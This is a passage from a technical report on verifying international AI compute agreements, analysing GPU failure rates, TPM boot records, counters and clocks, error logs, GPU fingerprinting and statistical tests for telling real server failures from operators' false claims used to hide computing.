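| 0.6 (Lablup, unreachable servers) | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
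| 1.8 (Meta's newer job, hardware) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 3.0 (Llama 3, hardware) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 4.9 (Lablup, all events) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

Out of 100,000 GPUs, anywhere from about 60 to about 3,400 could be not reporting, which would make it hard to set a fair allowance for missing reports.

All these figures are proxies drawn from counts of interrupted jobs, error codes and unavailable servers. A count of missing attestations from a working fleet would be much better. NVIDIA is well placed to use its Fleet Intelligence records to count how many enrolled chips miss their daily check and for how long. A few cloud providers could then match those gaps to their repair records.

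## Why failure rates differ between operators and countries

The allowance for missing attestations has to depend on the operator's failure rate. An operator whose servers fail three times as often as another's will have about three times as many missing attestations, even if neither cheats.

Reka, an AI start-up, rented GPUs from several cloud providers at once, so it could compare operators more directly than usual. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports weekly server failures at four anonymous providers. The table converts these to failures per 1,000 server-days, assuming eight GPUs per server.

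| Provider | GPUs | Early weeks | Once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 11 or more | 1.7 |
| B | 300 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 100 | 340 or more | 34 |
| C | 300 | Not given | 11 |
| D | 300 | Not given | 7.6 |

With 300 GPUs each, provider C had 15 times as many failures as provider B. These are rough estimates that include connection problems, and provider C's rate is three times higher in one row than in the other, with no explanation. Even so, an allowance that suited provider B would be far too small for provider C.

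Reka doesn't say which countries the providers were in. Failure rates probably differ between countries mainly because of what operators can get there, such as new chips, good cooling, steady power and official repairs.

### The age of the hardware

Provider A's failures fell by at least 85% after the early weeks, while provider B's were low from the start. Ormazabal and colleagues think differences like this depend mainly on whether earlier customers had already used a cluster for distributed training. Heavy use exposes weak parts, so operators can get the same benefit from a burn-in test, in which they run new hardware hard before relying on it.

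*SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes a similar improvement on "early-life" accelerators from an unnamed maker. A cluster of just over 1,600 chips initially had 5.52 disruptions a day. If each server held eight chips, that is about 28 per 1,000 server-days, or nine times the Llama 3 rate. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before training began, which suggested that some servers were already faulty. Microsoft started testing every server before giving it work and automated much of its fault detection. Between March and July 2025, the longest uninterrupted run of a large job rose from 24 hours to 80, and the share of accelerators available rose from 86.3% to 97.8%. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the tests and the automation.

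Engineers often describe failure rates over a product's life as a bathtub curve, which starts high, drops to a low and steady level, then rises as parts wear out. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015), which compares human and machine mortality, reports that hard drives at the storage company Backblaze failed at 5% a year for the first 18 months, 1.4% for the next 18 months and 12% after that. GPUs may follow a different timetable, but an operator that buys second-hand chips should expect to reach the rising part of the curve sooner.

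Even two batches of one product can age differently. Titan, a US supercomputer, used more than 30,000 GPUs between 2012 and 2019. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), its old and new batches failed through different mechanisms, so pooling their data would be misleading. About 22% of the 19,319 GPUs in the old batch dropped off the bus or had an uncorrectable memory error, while only a few in the new batch failed.

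It is harder to say whether newer generations are less reliable. Borrill cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. The Illinois supercomputer Delta ran both, but Cui and colleagues note that its H100s were still in early deployment and averaged 20% utilisation, compared with about 51% for its A100s. Comparing the two under those conditions would mix the effects of design, age and workload.

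### Heat, workload and bad servers

Titan's GPUs failed at different rates within one room. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) found the most failures at the top of each cabinet, farthest from the cooling unit. About 6% of the GPUs in the old batch dropped off the bus, but in some parts of the room more than 15% did. *SSH-Net* (2026) found the same vertical pattern for memory errors, and *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work linking the failures to how heat left the room.

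These papers all analyse the same Titan records, so they count as one piece of evidence. Two of them also use a GPU's position as a stand-in for temperature. The papers still suggest that an honest operator with poor cooling could have two or three times as many failures as one with the same chips in a better-cooled building.

Workload may matter as much. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) compares two Meta research clusters, one with 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other with 2.34. Staff also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the less reliable cluster. The paper suggests that that cluster's jobs may have worked the GPUs harder, but doesn't test this.

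The less reliable cluster's own failure rate varied even more, from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike the following summer. The rate also appeared to rise whenever Meta added a new health check, because the check detected faults that staff had missed. An operator that monitors its servers carefully can therefore look less reliable than one that doesn't.

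The last section's failure rate of 24 per 1,000 server-days for jobs on 1,024 GPUs also comes from these clusters, and it is probably too high to use as a baseline. Jobs about four times as large should have failed more often, but they ran longer between failures, around 10 hours. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, which may have distorted the average.

Repeated failures often come from a few bad servers, which Meta calls lemons. Meta identified 40 of them in two clusters, 1.2% of the servers in one and 1.7% in the other. Detecting lemons reduced the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. An operator with few spare servers may have to keep its lemons running, which would cause more gaps in its attestations.

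### Power and repairs

These studies contain less evidence about power quality. On Delta, a tornado disrupted the power and stopped the whole system. IBM describes a faulty power card that made one server cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150. A job on 768 GPUs then ran almost three times slower, but the affected GPUs were still working and could presumably have attested. Neither incident shows how many more attestation gaps an operator on a weak grid should expect.

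Repairs mostly affect the length of gaps. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that IBM keeps about 10% of its servers as spares. Its own staff can quickly replace a server's memory modules, but when the board that holds the GPUs fails, the vendor usually has to fix or replace it. *SIGMA* reports that the time Microsoft took to return a server to use fell from 56 hours to 5, but the calculation assumes that a replacement is available immediately. In practice, Microsoft also had to wait for outside servicing, and those schedules were the main limit on its repair times.

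Some repairs take weeks even at a large company. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 72,550 repair tickets from an unnamed operator, and three of its four authors work at Meta. Faults confined to one layer, such as the hardware or its firmware, took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while faults that spread through all four layers took 36.5 days. Only 528 tickets involved faults in all four layers, but an operator without official support might have long repairs much more often. At Llama 3's failure rate, 5.5-day gaps would give a silent share of 1.6%, and 36.5-day gaps would give 11%.

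Operators cut off from the manufacturer would probably have failure rates closer to the higher figure. A company that bought smuggled GPUs can hardly return a broken one under warranty. It might buy parts from a dealer or take them from other broken servers, which would also make the parts records described earlier harder to reconcile.

### What vivo and IBM counted

The phone maker vivo reports one of the largest improvements. Its *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says the "daily failure rate" of a cluster with thousands of GPUs was cut from 2% to 0.1%, but doesn't define the rate. If it means the share of servers that fail each day, the rate fell from 20 per 1,000 server-days to 1, which would be good but believable. If it means the share of GPUs, the fall could be from 160 per 1,000 server-days to 8. It is unlikely to mean the chance that anything in the cluster fails on a given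 day, because 0.1% would then be one failure in almost three years.

vivo credits the improvement to fixing recurring problems such as memory errors. It also keeps machines that have failed before out of large training runs, because they tend to fail again even after repair. If those machines no longer count towards the rate, some of the improvement comes from leaving them out. An inspectorate would still expect them to attest.

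IBM's count is clearer but narrower. Over two years, an average of about 2% of its servers crashed each month, rising to 5% in the worst case, or 0.7 and 1.6 crashes per 1,000 server-days. The count leaves out servers that kept running after one GPU failed, as well as the fault IBM saw most often, a slowdown in the link between a GPU and its server. Staff usually fixed that slowdown with a restart, which could interrupt attestations, so IBM would probably have more attestation gaps than crashes.

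Such details are easily lost when others quote the number. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites IBM's figures as "2-5%" of servers having hardware failures each month. This makes the worst case look like part of the normal range and presents a figure for crashes as a figure for all hardware failures.

### Accelerators from other makers

*ReviveMoE* is about recovering from failures in Huawei's Ascend processors. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, call failures unavoidable in systems with hundreds of these chips. But the failure rates they cite are from IBM and Meta, and both are for NVIDIA GPUs.

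An inspectorate shouldn't assume that those rates also apply to Ascend chips or Google's TPUs. It would need records from the companies that make and run them. Microsoft's experience suggests that a less mature accelerator can also fail in less familiar ways. Many of the early failures had no defined error code, and some chips hung. An honest operator might therefore be unable to say why a server had stopped reporting, and a rule that held operators responsible for unexplained gaps would penalise them for using new hardware.

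### Whose record sets the baseline

Giving every operator the same baseline would be unfair to unreliable operators and would give reliable ones room to cheat. At 3 failures per 1,000 server-days, for example, an inspectorate would expect 41 failures a year from a provider with 300 GPUs. Reka's provider C had about 156, so it would be under constant suspicion. Provider B had about 10, so it could report 31 fake failures as well without exceeding the baseline.

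The alternative is to compare each operator with its own past, but an operator that expected this would have a reason to inflate its early failure count. If it doubled the count by adding one false claim for every real failure, it could later replace the false claims with real evasion, and its record would look unchanged.

Early random checks would quickly expose that many false claims. But an operator could raise its real failure rate instead, by skipping burn-in tests, running its servers hot or keeping failure-prone machines in service. Inspectors would find that every failure was real. The operator could then fix these problems and hide false claims in the gap between the old failure rate and the new one. Even an honest operator would be allowed too many failures if the inspectorate set its baseline in the early weeks, since Provider A's early rate was nearly seven times its later one.

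### Blending the two records

A compromise is to start with the pooled rate of all operators and move towards the operator's own rate as evidence accumulates. The gamma–Poisson estimate does this with

estimated rate = (a + failures) / (b + server-days)

The inspectorate treats the pooled record as equivalent to having already observed *a* failures in *b* server-days. The ratio *a*/*b* is the pooled rate, and *b* determines how much weight that rate gets. The method assumes that each operator's failures occur independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), and that these rates vary between operators according to a gamma distribution with mean *a*/*b* and standard deviation (√*a*)/*b*.

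Suppose that a is 3 and b is 1,000. The pooled rate is then 3 per 1,000 server-days, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. An operator with 50 old servers has 9 failures in its first 20 days, or 1,000 server-days. Its own rate is 9 per 1,000, and the estimate is

(3 + 9) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 6 per 1,000 server-days

If it goes on failing at the same rate, the estimate rises as follows:

| Days | Server-days | Failures | Estimate per 1,000 | Weight on own record |
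|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 60 | 3,000 | 27 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 180 | 9,000 | 81 | 8.4 | 90% |

This works well for a small operator, because a few unlucky failures don't immediately change its baseline, but the baseline eventually rises if the failure rate stays high. For a large operator, the result is almost the same as using only the operator's own record. An operator with 12,500 servers accumulates 1,000 server-days in less than two hours, and after one day its own record has 93% of the weight.

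Raising b would slow this down, but it would also imply that operators have nearly identical failure rates. For the pooled record to count as much as three months of the large operator's data, b would have to be about 1.1 million. The standard deviation of failure rates between operators would then be only 0.05 per 1,000 server-days. Meta's two clusters alone make that implausible.

The main problem is that the formula assumes a steady failure rate. When a driver bug affects 12,500 servers for a month, the formula counts it as 375,000 server-days of evidence about the operator's usual rate, although it is only one bad month. An inspectorate could instead limit how much each month counts. If every month counted as 500 server-days, regardless of the operator's size, the operator's own record would have half the weight in the estimate after two months and 90% after 18. An operator would then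 have to inflate its failure rate for much longer to benefit, while inspectors continued to check its claims.

The drawback is that an honest operator with bad hardware would also wait 18 months for a baseline that mostly reflected its own record. Until then, the inspectorate would need some other evidence that the operator's failures were normal. Any error in the baseline also lets an evader hide some computing, and "How much computing could be hidden among claimed failures" estimates the amount.

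### What a fair agreement would need

An inspectorate needs one definition of failure. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes fixed 73% of failures. Counting those failures would make the expected rate of missing attestations far too high, because such a restart needn't interrupt attestations. The inspectorate would do better to count gaps in attestation, for example each time a server misses two in a row. It should record the length of each gap and the number of chips affected, and count a site-wide power cut as one event. Operators should have to take a server out of service after a set number of gaps, so that they can't keep faulty servers as cover for evasion.

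Inspectors could set a new cluster's baseline failure rate with a witnessed acceptance test, in which they watch the cluster run for a month. With 250 servers, that is 7,500 server-days, and at 3 failures per 1,000 server-days they would expect about 22 failures. The count could range from about 14 to 32 by chance, so the test would give only a rough rate. It should start after the early failures have subsided, and inspectors should choose the workload and record the temperature. Otherwise, the operator could run the cluster hot to get a higher baseline.

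A month of testing also can't reveal every kind of failure. Kulkarni and colleagues found that pre-production test plans for three AI platforms covered only 20% to 25% of the ways they expected faults to spread. The inspectorate would therefore have to revise the baseline as real failures appeared.

Each operator's missing attestations should go into a shared record that lists the chip's model, batch, age, cooling and typical workload. The inspectorate could then compare a five-year-old A100 with other five-year-old A100s rather than with a new Blackwell. If one operator's chips failed three times as often as similar chips elsewhere, the inspectorate would have good reason to examine the cooling, the repair records and some of the broken boards.

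Operators may not want rivals to see how unreliable their hardware is, but the inspectorate could publish only the pooled rates. Pooled rates are harder to interpret when only one country uses a chip model. If nearly all of the Ascend chips in the record belonged to Chinese operators, a high pooled rate could mean that the chips were unreliable or that several operators had coordinated to inflate their reported failures. The other side would have to rely more on witnessed tests, or buy some of the chips and test them itself.

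## What boot records, counters and clocks show after a reset

An inspectorate can use an operator's failure rate to estimate how many gaps to expect, but not to determine why one particular server stopped sending attestations for three days. Once the server is back online, inspectors can get some of the evidence from its security hardware, which may hold a record of how the server last started, a count of its resets and a clock that runs only while it has power. These can often show whether the server was on or off during the gap, but not what its GPUs computed.

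Most of this evidence comes from the server rather than its GPUs. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds keys and signs statements about the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) defines what a TPM records and signs. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer version from March 2026, but servers generally keep the TPM they came with, so an inspectorate would have to handle several versions.

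### Replaying the boot record

A server's TPM keeps the same kind of measured-boot register as the chips in the first section. Suppose the server loads its firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system. Starting from zero, the register takes three values in turn:

R1 = H( 0 ‖ H(firmware) )

R2 = H( R1 ‖ H(boot loader) )

R3 = H( R2 ‖ H(operating system) )

The TPM signs only R3, and nobody can work back from a hash to the software that produced it, so the server also keeps an event log of what it measured at each stage. The inspectorate repeats the calculation from the log and checks that it ends at R3. The log is an ordinary file that the operator can edit, but deleting the boot loader's entry or swapping two entries makes the calculation end at a different value.

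The calculation can't verify the first code that runs, because no earlier code can measure it. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that a checker has to trust the manufacturer for that code.

Software can reset some TPM registers to zero while the server is running. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) requires the TPM to return an error if software tries to reset any of the others. On standard servers, these others include the registers that hold the boot record, which therefore return to their starting values only when the server restarts.

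A restart also erases the record of whatever ran before it, so the boot record alone can't show whether untrusted software ran between two attestations. The Trusted Computing Group therefore has the TPM count its resets.

### Counting resets

A TPM adds one to its reset count whenever it starts up after losing its previous state, such as after a reboot or a power cut. A separate restart count rises when the machine wakes from sleep or measures its software again without a full reboot, and returns to zero at the next reset. Data-centre servers rarely sleep, so a rise in the restart count is worth asking about, although some security software routinely causes one.

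The TPM includes both counts and the firmware version in every attestation it signs, but it often disguises these values by adding a secret number to each. The secret numbers differ for each signing key. Without them, two companies could compare attestations and work out that they came from the same server, because a server's combination of counts and firmware version may be unique. The TPM leaves the values undisguised only if the signing key belongs to the endorsement hierarchy, a family of keys tied to the chip's identity, or to the platform hierarchy, which the server's firmware normally controls.

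The secret number added to the reset count stays the same for each key, so an inspectorate can still count resets between attestations signed with the same key. If the true count goes from 41 to 42 and the key's secret number is 5,000, the signed counts are 5,041 and 5,042, which show one reset. If the second attestation is signed with a new key whose number is 8,000, its count is 8,042, which the inspectorate can't compare with 5,041. An agreement should therefore register one key for each server and require notice before an operator changes it.

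An operator can also set the counts and the clock to zero by clearing the TPM, which people normally do when a machine changes owners. Clearing makes the old attestation key unusable, provided that nobody could copy it to another machine. The inspectorate would see an unfamiliar key and know that continuity had ended. An honest operator might clear a TPM while reinstalling a server, so operators need to give advance notice of clearing too.

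### A clock that stops with the power

A TPM keeps two measures of running time in milliseconds, which the specification calls Time and Clock. Time restarts from zero when its circuit loses power, and no software can set it. Clock resumes from roughly where it stopped, so unless someone adjusts it, it approximates the total time the TPM has been powered.

tpm2-tools' *tpm2_gettime(1)*, the manual page for an open-source program that reads these values, includes a sample in which Time and Clock both stand at 13,673,142 and the reset count is zero. That TPM had run for about 3.8 hours since someone last cleared it, without a reset. Ordinary attestations include Clock and both counts. For a signed value of Time, the inspectorate has to make a separate request.

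Clock can return to an earlier value after a sudden loss of power. The TPM may save it to permanent memory as rarely as every 2²² milliseconds (about 70 minutes), so a power cut can erase up to that much running time. After an unclean shutdown, the TPM turns off a flag called "safe" to show that Clock may be repeating earlier values, and turns it on again the next time it saves Clock. If software shuts the TPM down properly, Clock normally keeps its full value and the flag stays on.

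The flag could help to distinguish a power failure from a planned shutdown, but an inspectorate that received one attestation a day would seldom see it switched off. If a server restarts at a random time of day, the chance that its daily attestation will fall within the 70 minutes when the flag can be off is at most about 5% (70 of the day's 1,440 minutes). An extra attestation at every start-up would solve this, but the inspectorate still could not tell a failed power supply from a pulled plug.

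Software can also move Clock forwards, but never backwards. The Trusted Computing Group expects software to make one large adjustment after each start-up to cover the time the machine was off. On a server managed this way, Clock would advance by 72 hours in three days whether or not the server was running. A small advance is good evidence that the server was off, but unless the agreement forbids adjustments, a large advance is little evidence that it was running.

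Clock isn't very accurate either. The standard requires its normal rate to be within 15% of real time, but the error can reach 32.5% when software has also adjusted the rate. An inspectorate could measure each server's error in weeks when no reports are missing.

### Two attestations 72 hours apart

Suppose two servers attest at noon on Monday and not again until noon on Thursday. The agreement forbids adjusting Clock, and each server uses the same key both times.

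| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Advance in Clock | 1 hour | 71 hours |
| Rise in reset count | 1 | 0 |
| Time on Monday | 900 hours | 900 hours |
| Time on Thursday | 20 minutes | 971 hours |

Server A was off for most of the gap. To put a limit on how long it could have been running, the inspectorate can assume that the reset erased a full 70 minutes and that Clock was running as slowly as possible:

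longest time on = (advance in Clock + 70 minutes × resets) / (1 − 0.325)

= (60 + 70) / 0.675 ≈ 193 minutes

So the server was off for at least 68 of the 72 hours. This holds even if the operator broke the rule against adjusting Clock, because a forward adjustment would only make the server seem to have run longer. The limit becomes looser with every reset. Thirty resets could account for 35 hours of missing running time, but an inspectorate would want to know why a server had restarted 30 times in three days.

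Time also shows roughly when Server A stopped and started. On Thursday it had been running for 20 minutes, so it started at about 11:40. The other 40 minutes recorded by Clock must have passed between Monday's attestation and the shutdown, so the server stopped at about 12:40 on Monday, or as late as 13:50 if the power cut erased 70 minutes from Clock. A repair ticket for a dead power supply should give similar times.

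This is strong evidence about Server A but weaker evidence about its GPUs, because the TPM belongs to the server and can't show whether someone moved the GPUs to another machine while Server A was off.

Server B kept its power throughout. Its missing hour is an error of 1.4%, well within the standard's tolerance. The Time value, which software can't set, also advanced by 71 hours, so nobody had simply moved Clock forwards. An operator that blamed a power cut for Server B's missing attestations would be wrong or lying.

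Because Server B didn't reset, its boot record also covers the whole gap. The record's registers can't return to their starting values without a reset, so if Thursday's values match Monday's, the server did not boot into different software in between. An operator could still have used the approved software to run a program the boot record doesn't cover, such as a prohibited training job.

The readings for Server B fit a broken network cable, a hung reporting program or an operator that blocked the reports, and nothing in the TPM shows which it was. Switch logs may show when a link failed, but the operator runs the switches. The cause is easier to identify if other servers behind the same switch stopped reporting at the same time, or if the inspectorate has a second connection to the server.

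Only power or network measurements from outside the server could show whether the GPUs sat idle or ran at full load for three days.

These readings also assume that nobody has tampered with the TPM, as the Trusted Computing Group does when it assesses how reliable Clock is. That is reasonable for a company managing its own laptops, but less so for a state with unlimited physical access to its servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could probably bypass checks built into chips until researchers have made substantial progress. Inspectors could at least seal the server's case and photograph its motherboard.

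### Numbering the reports

TPMs also provide monotonic counters, which can go up but not down. Segall points out in *Other TPM Features* that they rise only when something deliberately increments them, so they don't measure time. An inspectorate could use one to number the reports.

Suppose the reporting program on Server B increments a counter for every hourly report, and the last report before the gap was number 210. If the first report after it is number 283, the program made 72 reports that never arrived, so the fault or blockage lay somewhere downstream of the program. If the first report is number 211, the program made none during the gap, so it had hung or someone had stopped it. The numbering is only as reliable as the program, so the inspectorate should read it alongside the boot record.

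The Trusted Computing Group uses a similar method to protect the logs of commands that a TPM has carried out. An untrusted party stores these logs outside the TPM. The TPM increments a counter when each new log begins, and a log begins only when there is something to record, so nobody can dismiss a missing log as irrelevant. But a sudden loss of power erases the running hash needed to verify the current log, so an honest operator could be unable to prove that the log is complete.

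### The traces each event should leave

The table below extends the comparison to six common explanations for a gap. Its entries apply when nobody adjusts Clock and the server normally keeps the same TPM and signing key.

| Event | What the TPM should show | Other traces | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Reset count up by 1, Clock behind by about the length of the outage, "safe" off at first | Power fault in the server's hardware log, silence from other machines on the same supply | The TPM signs its readings, and the operator keeps the hardware log |
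| Driver crash | No change, or reset count up by 1 if staff reboot the server | Error code in the operating system's log, possibly a continuing heartbeat | The operator keeps the error log |
| Network cut | No change in either count, Clock keeps pace | Link failure in switch logs, numbered reports that never arrived | The TPM signs its readings, and the operator runs the switches |
| GPU board replacement | Reset count up by 1, Clock behind by the time the server was off | New GPU identities, a broken board in store | The manufacturer certifies the new GPUs, and inspectors can examine the old board |
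| Firmware change | Usually reset count up by 1, possibly a new boot record | New firmware measurement in the GPU's attestation | The GPU signs the measurement, and the manufacturer supplies the reference value |
| Removal to another site | Reset count up by 1, Clock behind by at least the time in transit | Timed replies from a different distance, broken seals | The inspectorate times the replies, but the operator's network can delay them |

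Deliberately switching off a server leaves the same trace as a power failure, so a matching trace doesn't prove the operator's account. A trace that contradicts the account is more informative, for example if the operator blames a dead power supply for a gap in attestations but the server never reset during it. Even then, a technician may just have written the wrong cause on a ticket, so the inspectorate should ask the operator before drawing a conclusion.

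Replacing a motherboard usually disrupts the record more than replacing a GPU board, because the new motherboard usually comes with a new TPM, which has its own counts, clock and keys. The operator should keep the old motherboard so that inspectors can try to read the final values. If someone moves only the GPUs, the old server's TPM will show a reset or a period without power, and the GPUs will reappear with a different TPM. An inspectorate that had recorded which GPUs belonged with which TPM would notice the change.

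The TPM has its own firmware, and each attestation includes a value that changes when the firmware changes. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), users previously had no cryptographic way to prove that a TPM was running the firmware they expected. The new specification added one, but TPMs that follow only the older standard may lack it.

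### What the GPUs sign and what the operator can edit

A GPU appears to sign much less information about its history. Neither NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence nor Intel's sample result includes a signed reset count or clock. These documents aren't full specifications, so current NVIDIA GPUs may be able to sign such a value, but an inspectorate shouldn't plan on it until NVIDIA confirms it.

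If a single GPU resets while its server keeps running, the reset may not appear in either the TPM's statements or the GPU's signed report. NVIDIA's description doesn't mention the server's TPM, so an inspectorate that wanted both kinds of evidence would probably have to collect the TPM's statements separately.

The other records are more detailed but easier to change.

| Record | Where it is | Signed by the hardware? | Can the operator change it? |
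|---|---|---|---|
| TPM counts and clock | TPM | Yes | It can move Clock forwards or clear the TPM |
| GPU firmware measurements | GPU | Yes | It can't alter a signed value, but it can withhold one |
| Xid error codes | Operating system's log | No | Yes |
| Memory-error and row-remapping counts | GPU, read by software on the server | NVIDIA describes no signature | It can change the copy that leaves the server |
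| Management controller's log | Separate processor on the motherboard | Usually not | Usually, because it administers the controller |

Press reports that Fleet Intelligence signs power, temperature and network-delay readings, if they are right, would still leave the last three records unsigned.

**Xid codes** are numbers that NVIDIA's driver writes to the operating system's log when a GPU reports an error. Lablup lists what staff normally need to do after each code, and the inspectorate can compare this with the TPM's readings. Code 79 means a GPU has dropped off the bus. This requires a reboot of the whole server, so the reset count should rise. Code 119, for a control processor that has stopped responding, and codes 145 and 149, for faults in the links between GPUs, require a reset of the GPU alone. After codes 31, 43 and 94, which cover some memory errors and halted programs, restarting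 the program is enough.

If an operator shows the inspectorate a log with code 79 but the TPM's reset count hasn't changed, either the GPU came back without the usual reboot or the log is wrong. A higher reset count with no code 79 in the log proves less, because staff sometimes reboot a server when resetting one GPU would have been enough. Staff on the Delta supercomputer did this after control-processor errors.

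A missing Xid code isn't suspicious in itself. Seven of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded had no code. The GPU driver can't detect a network card that disappears or an optical cable that fails, and a slowed connection between a GPU and its server produces no code either. A sudden power cut may also stop the server before the driver can write anything.

**Memory records** can help show whether the same board came back. A GPU keeps running totals of its memory errors and of the faulty rows it has replaced with spares. These replacements are permanent, so the number of replaced rows shouldn't fall. If a GPU's records show five replaced rows before the gap and two afterwards, either someone has changed the board or one of the records is wrong. An operator that blames failing memory should usually be able to show that one of the totals rose before the gap.

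**The management controller** is a small computer on the motherboard that can keep running while the rest of the server is off. It logs events such as overheating and failed power supplies. For Server A, its log should show a power fault early on Monday afternoon and a replacement part shortly before 11:40 on Thursday. If the times don't match, the inspectorate can ask about the specific discrepancy, but a match would only modestly support a hardware fault, because the operator can also see the TPM's readings.

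The simplest way to make these logs harder to rewrite is for the server to send each entry to the inspectorate as it occurs, so the operator can't later remove entries from before the gap. The inspectorate would still have to rely on the operator's copy for entries made during the gap, unless the server could send them over a separate connection.

### Sorting error logs automatically

At the failure rates given earlier, an operator with 100,000 GPUs could have 37 hardware failures a day, so an inspectorate might want software to read the logs. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside a training job, captures its output and emails the user a probable cause if the job fails. The tool searches the output for 15 text patterns, in order from most specific to most general, and stops at the first match.

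The tool scored a macro-F1 of 0.997 out of 1 on 12 kinds of failure. The F1 score for each kind combines the share of its cases that the tool finds with the share of the tool's labels for that kind that are correct, and macro-F1 averages these scores across all kinds. A method that used only the job's exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, scored 0.133 across all 15 kinds.

The test was narrow. Agarwal and Ekbal call the 12 classes "hardware-reproduced" because they caused each failure on a real GPU, a single Tesla V100. Most of the failures were software errors, such as a missing file or a division by zero, which stop a training job without stopping attestations. For three more classes, including faults in communication between GPUs, they used synthetic logs because the machine couldn't reproduce the failures. The tool also correctly labelled 23 of 24 logs from public bug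 reports, but with so few logs, its true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

The test included no deceptive operators, so its result doesn't show how well the tool would handle them. The tool only matches text, and operators control the text in their own logs, so a log forged to resemble a GPU fault would get the same label as a real one. An inspectorate could reasonably use such a tool to sort claims before people examined them, but the label wouldn't make the log more credible. To test whether software can detect false claims, researchers would have to mix forged logs with real ones and measure how many of the forgeries it detected.

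### Checking that the same GPUs came back

An inspectorate that doubts the logs can still test the GPUs. In Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method, each of a GPU's processing blocks repeatedly tries to add one to a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. Tiny manufacturing differences affect that order, so each GPU produces a slightly different pattern.

The inspectorate would record the patterns before the GPUs entered service. A number called a seed changes the timing of the race, and each seed gives a different pattern on the same GPU. A fresh seed for each check would serve the same purpose as a nonce.

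Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200 GPUs with two seeds and ran each combination ten times, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

Small error rates matter when a server has eight GPUs. If each GPU has a 98.8% chance of matching its record and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails to match is

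1 − 0.988⁸ ≈ 9%

An inspectorate that ran one test on every GPU after each of 13,500 gaps would find at least one apparent mismatch after about 1,240 of those gaps, even if nobody had swapped anything. It should repeat the test before treating a mismatch as evidence of a swap. Repeating it may not be enough in a large fleet, because the 480 runs came from only 24 GPUs, and patterns that differ clearly among 24 GPUs may be hard to tell apart among 100,000. The inspectorate could reduce that problem by comparing each GPU with its own stored record instead of searching the whole fleet for the closest match.

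Nobody has yet shown that the patterns survive the events that cause gaps. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycling and temperature changes among the conditions that still need testing. A useful next experiment would be to record the patterns of a few hundred GPUs, switch the GPUs off for three days, move some of them to another building and test them all again.

The method would also need very consistent timing if the same reply had to show where a GPU was. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would make the GPU's distance uncertain by more than 4,000 km. An inspectorate could avoid this by using the fingerprint for identity and a separate, faster reply for distance, but the faster reply would again depend on the GPU's secret key.

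Even if the fingerprints proved stable, they would still match if the eight GPUs had spent the three days working in another building.

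## What statistical tests can and cannot separate

An inspectorate that can't explain why one server's attestation is missing can still examine all of an operator's missing attestations together. One faked power failure may look exactly like a real one, but a thousand would raise the total number of reported failures, and they might also occur at unusual times or in unusual parts of the building.

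At the Llama 3 rate, an operator with a single cluster of 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would have 37 hardware faults a day. For simplicity, we assume that each fault causes one gap and that the inspectorate already knows this rate.

### Counting a month's gaps

At 37 gaps a day, the inspectorate should expect 1,110 in a 30-day month. If faults occur independently at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical month's count is from the average, is therefore √1,110, or about 33.

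A simple test raises an alarm when the count is three standard deviations above the mean, here about 1,210 gaps. An honest operator would reach that level by chance in roughly 1 month in 700. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (2015) describes a similar rule for missing nuclear material, in which inspectors set the alarm at two to three standard deviations of the measurement error.

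An operator that added 100 false claims a month would set off the alarm about half the time, and one that added 160 would set it off about 95% of the time. The large covert project described earlier needed 5,000 gaps, or about 417 a month over a year. That would take the monthly total past 1,500 and almost certainly set off the alarm in the first month. But an operator that added only 50 a month would set it off about 1 month in 14.

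Real faults aren't independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures at Meta to one firmware bug. Seven servers caused Meta's 37 interruptions from numerical errors. Even if every other fault were independent, that clustering would raise the variance of Meta's total interruption count (678) by at least 23%.

Shared equipment has a larger effect. If three or four switches failed each month and each cut off 32 servers, the variance of the monthly count would be about four times the mean. The standard deviation would double to 67, and the threshold for a three-sigma alarm would have to rise from 1,210 to about 1,310. If the inspectorate left the threshold at 1,210, an honest operator would trigger the alarm in about 7% of months, or nearly once a year. If it raised the threshold, an evader could make 200 false claims a month instead of 100.

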